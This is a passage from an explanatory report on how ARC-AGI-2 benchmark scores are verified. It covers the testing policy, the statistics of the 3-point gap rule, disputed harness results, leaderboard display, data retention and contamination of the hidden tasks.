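That figure is much too low as the cost of the panel's 100 percent score. To find at least two solvers for each task, the Foundation also had to pay everyone who tried and failed. Dividing the total pay by the 1,417 candidate tasks gives $71 to $84 each, about the same as the leaderboard's cap for machines of roughly $83 a task. By that comparison, even Poetiq's expensive system cost less than the panel.

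All these figures reflect the cost of bringing volunteers to a test room in San Diego, and ordinary labour would be far cheaper. At $20 an hour, the median attempt of 2.3 minutes costs 77 cents. In December 2025, a person at that wage would have been cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash was roughly as accurate as the average test-taker and cost 4 cents, about a nineteenth of the 77 cents for a person.

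## Which scores are verified, and whether the others should count

In late February 2026, the best score the Foundation had verified on ARC-AGI-2's unpublished tasks was 84.6 percent. Confluence Labs, a research start-up, was reporting 97.9 percent, but it had measured that score itself, on the public tasks.

### How the Foundation tests a model

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the Foundation decides which models to test. It looks for widely used public models, and a company that sells access to its model must take in more than $10 million a month. The Foundation reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that handles many kinds of problems, so it has less to gain from tuning the model to one test. This argument is only partly convincing, because the largest laboratories also publish ARC scores on their model cards and benefit from high ones.

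The Foundation sends each semi-private task to the model, and the model returns an answer grid. By default the model has no tools, so it can't run a program to check a rule against the examples. Web search stays off partly because a search could expose the hidden tasks online. The Foundation runs the set once at each reasoning level. If technical failures spoil the results for a level, it may leave that level out and explain why.

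Every provider must first agree to zero data retention, meaning it keeps no copy of the tasks. The Foundation publishes its result within 30 days of a new model's release. Five AI laboratories were already donating when ARC Prize announced its verification programme, but sponsors cannot ask for a delay. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing it.

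An outside academic panel reviews the policy and methods, but not every result. Its members are the psychologist Todd Gureckis, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the computer scientist Vishal Misra. For verified models, the Foundation publishes the outputs on public tasks, so outsiders can check those scores, but they have to take the scores on hidden tasks on trust.

### Outside systems and the 3-point rule

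Many of the disputed scores come from a harness, which is software around a model that prompts it repeatedly, runs code or checks its answers. A team that wants the Foundation to verify such a system must publish the full code. The Foundation's board then picks a few exceptional entries and may consult the panel.

The system has to run from a single Kaggle notebook in under 12 hours. It may call commercial models over the internet, within the usual $10,000 cap. Foundation staff check the code for anything that records the tasks or contacts unknown services, then swap in the hidden tasks and start the run. They reimburse up to $2,500 for a new high score.

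Finally, ARC Prize compares the system's public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-2 it accepts a new score if the two differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The margin is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A system that had memorised the public answers would do much worse on the semi-private tasks, so the gap between its scores should exceed the margin.

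Three points is a tight margin for sets of 120 tasks. If a system has an 85 percent chance of solving any task drawn at random, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120), or about 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 4.6 points. If the two sets were independent random draws, a system with the same 85 percent chance on both would fail the 3-point rule about half the time.

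Matching the sets for difficulty lowers that figure. If each set contains 90 tasks the system always solves and 30 it solves 40 percent of the time, its expected score is still 85 percent, but only the 30 uncertain tasks add noise. The standard error of the difference falls to about 3.2 points, and the system would break the rule roughly a third of the time. However, the Foundation matched the sets on human accuracy, and tasks equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

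Systems near the top are less likely to fail the rule by chance. Even with independent draws, a system at 95 percent would fail it about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for a system at 54 percent. A failure is therefore a good reason to inspect a system's code and data, but poor evidence of cheating. The same noise affects verified scores, so Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6 percent, for example, is indistinguishable from 85.

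### The disputed scores

Poetiq's harness has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it, check the result and fix the errors, and it combines several independent runs. In late 2025 the system scored 61 percent on the public tasks and 54 percent in the Foundation's test, according to Aigazine. That 7-point drop would break the current rule, although with independent draws, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The Foundation published the 54 percent score anyway, and it acknowledges in its policy that some earlier verified entries may not meet today's criteria.

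*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports a higher score, 95.1 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imbue's system starts with a program that returns the input grid unchanged. A language model proposes changes, and the system scores each new program and tends to pick the better ones for further changes, for up to 16 rounds. A program's score is based 90 percent on fit to the example pairs, 7 percent on a model's assessment of whether the program will work on the test grids, and 3 percent on simplicity.

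The two smaller components are included because a program can fit every example and still fail the test. In one public task, all the examples have a red dividing line with a pattern on its left. One test grid has a yellow line that stops short, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that finds the line by its red color would score perfectly on the examples and get both test grids wrong.

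Confluence Labs also has a model write programs, lets it build on its earlier work and gives it a way to measure its progress. Confluence Labs called ARC-AGI-2 "saturated" in its launch announcement. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a third system, in which a model can hand parts of a puzzle to copies of itself.

| System | Set | Model alone | With harness | Cost per task | Outcome |
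|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | Public | – | 61% | – | Lower score in the Foundation's test |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | 54% | about $31 | Verified |
| Poetiq, GPT-5.2 | Public | – | 75% | under $8 | Company's own figure |
| Symbolica, Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | 79.03% | 85.28% | $6.94 | Company's own figure |
| Imbue, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | Submitted, but testing was on hold |
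| Confluence Labs | Public | – | 97.9% | $11.77 | Company's own figure |

Imbue asked for a test on the semi-private tasks, but learned that the Foundation had paused evaluations of new community submissions. Cost can't have been the obstacle, because at the reported prices a run of 120 tasks would cost about $1,050 for Imbue's system and $1,400 for Confluence Labs', far below the cap. Both companies had also published their code.

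Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores without a harness suggest how Imbue's score might have changed on the hidden tasks. The model scored 88.1 percent on the public set, compared with the 77.1 percent that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a post quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The lower figure appears to be the Foundation's semi-private result. Chance would produce an 11-point gap only about one time in forty, so the public tasks were probably easier for this model, perhaps because it had seen some of them.

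Imbue's harness removed about 59 percent of the model's failures on the public set. If it did the same on the semi-private set, the system would have scored about 91 percent. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the system could have passed 85 percent in a verified test. Symbolica scored 85.28 percent, so even a small drop on the hidden tasks would have put it below 85 percent.

Differences in settings can distort these comparisons too. Symbolica measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.15 percent on the public tasks, well below its verified 37.6 percent, but the verified run allowed twice as much reasoning. Symbolica also gives two public scores for GPT-5.2, 59.81 percent on 107 tasks and 53.33 percent on all 120. Both equal 64 solved tasks, so Symbolica evidently counted the 13 missing tasks as failures in the lower score. The company disclosed this in a note, but someone who saw only the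 chart could easily miss it.

Open code and public tasks let other people repeat a result, which a company's announcement alone does not. The 2026 claims, like Poetiq's before them, were also useful early warnings, since verified models without a harness had passed 90 percent by October 2026. But a public result is too uncertain to establish that a particular system reached a particular score unless it exceeds that score by about ten points.

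### What the Community Leaderboard displays

The Foundation also runs a Community Leaderboard for systems it has not chosen to verify. The page included self-reported scores in May 2026, when falcor84 shared it on the forum Hacker News in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. By June, the Foundation described such scores as "untrustworthy by design" in its repository's guidelines. It still collected them but displayed only verified scores, because it wanted the page to highlight ideas instead of ranking systems.

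The self-reported scores were back by late November. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now labels each result with the task set used, and explains that the Foundation ran the semi-private tests while entrants reported all other results. It lists a company called Noemon at 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 using Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not list Imbue or Confluence Labs. According to the label, Noemon's score is on the public training tasks, which are easier than the evaluation tasks. If the label is right, the score is not comparable with Imbue's.

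### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

In June 2026 the Foundation declined to run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on unpublished tasks because of the company's data-retention terms. The Foundation had good reason to be strict, because a stored copy of the tasks could accidentally end up in training data, and to replace a leaked set it would have to write new tasks and test them on people again.

Anthropic's reason was probably also security, in its case against misuse. A company that keeps prompts for a while can investigate misuse that shows up only across many requests, and exempting one customer would leave a gap in that record. Both positions are reasonable, but together they left Fable 5 without a semi-private score at the time. A model can therefore be missing from the leaderboard for reasons unrelated to how well it did.

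The Foundation did score a later model in the series, Claude Fable 5.2, which ARC Prize lists at 93.8 percent in November 2026. The policy requires a no-retention agreement from every provider, so Anthropic had presumably accepted one by then.

### Whether the hidden tasks are still a fair test

The Foundation has worried about public tasks in training data since at least 2024. ARC Prize warned in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that many leading models had trained on material from the code-sharing site GitHub, including solutions to the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation also publishes the ARC-AGI-2 public tasks on GitHub.

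In 2025, while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the Foundation noticed the model writing "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The test had given it only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. ARC's own displays use green for 3 and magenta for 6, so the model had evidently learned the convention in training. Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that they had become too closely adapted to this kind of puzzle. They could not tell whether the developers intended this or how much it raised scores.

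The model's knowledge that 3 means green shows that it had seen ARC material before, though it doesn't reveal the answer to any task. Practice on similar puzzles would also help on the hidden tasks, because the same designers made all the sets to the same pattern. Verification can't detect that advantage. The San Diego volunteers had only a short tutorial, so a verified score of 95 percent may partly reflect far more practice than the volunteers had.

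The Foundation admits that the semi-private tasks can also leak directly. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed results for 13 models or model families from nine companies. Each test through a company's own service puts the tasks on another outside server, where a contract protects them. The contest adds a smaller risk because its provisional rankings use the semi-private set, and entrants submitted 15,154 programs in 2025. The scores can gradually leak information about the tasks, a problem that weakened ARC-AGI-1.

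ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to watch for leaks. If the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have become as familiar to models as the public ones. But under the 3-point rule, a narrow gap counts as a sign of a trustworthy result. The scores should agree both when neither set has leaked and when both have, so the gap alone can't distinguish between the two cases. For any one system, noise could also easily hide a five-point gain from a leak.

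Results on the contest's offline private test address this worry better. Chollet and colleagues call its tasks "theoretically free from leakage", so the four teams that passed 85 percent there in December 2026 did not need leaked tasks. Their success makes the commercial models' scores easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that those scores are free from leakage. Contest teams can still gain an advantage by practicing on artificial puzzles.

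### Who chooses, and what a harness score measures

Another objection is that one small nonprofit decides which systems get a verified score. This matters little for large companies, since the Foundation now tests most major models soon after release. Small teams have a harder time, as Imbue found, though some individuals have received verified scores. ARC Prize credits Jeremy Berman with a verified 29.4 percent and Eric Pang with 26 percent, both in September 2025. Johan Land's system, built on GPT-5.2, later reached 72.9 percent on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task, according to Symbolica.

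The Foundation has to limit which systems it tests, because every run exposes the hidden tasks again. It could reduce its discretion by publishing a fixed rule, for example that it will test any open system whose public score beats the verified record by ten points. Imbue's and Confluence Labs' results would both have qualified under that rule in February 2026.

People also dispute what a harness score measures. Critics can argue that a high score reflects the software rather than the model, especially when its makers designed the software for ARC. Imbue's system, for instance, penalises programs that refer to particular colours, a rule that is useful for these puzzles but for little else. Chollet and colleagues likewise describe the harnesses of 2025 as domain-specific.

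But the score still depends heavily on the model. With the same software and prompts, Imbue scored 34 percent using the open model Kimi K2.5, 61.4 percent using Gemini 3 Flash and 95.1 percent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. This setup removed a quarter of Kimi's failures, about 42 percent of Flash's and 59 percent of Pro's. By that measure it helped the strongest model most, so in this case it was hardly a substitute for the model's ability.

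A minimal test can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test of this newer, interactive benchmark held back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI enabled one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

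The Foundation has since tested models both ways and reported the results separately. It found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's tools for managing its memory. The second run also cost about a third less. The effect should be much smaller on ARC-AGI-2, where a model answers each task in one go and has no earlier moves to remember.

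Separate labels make sense for ARC-AGI-2 too. The model-only score is the fairer comparison with the volunteers, who couldn't run code, while the harness score better shows what someone can achieve with current AI. The two may become harder to distinguish, though. Chollet and colleagues expected companies to build general versions of these harnesses into their commercial services, and a customer who sees only the final answer can't tell how much of the work the model did alone.
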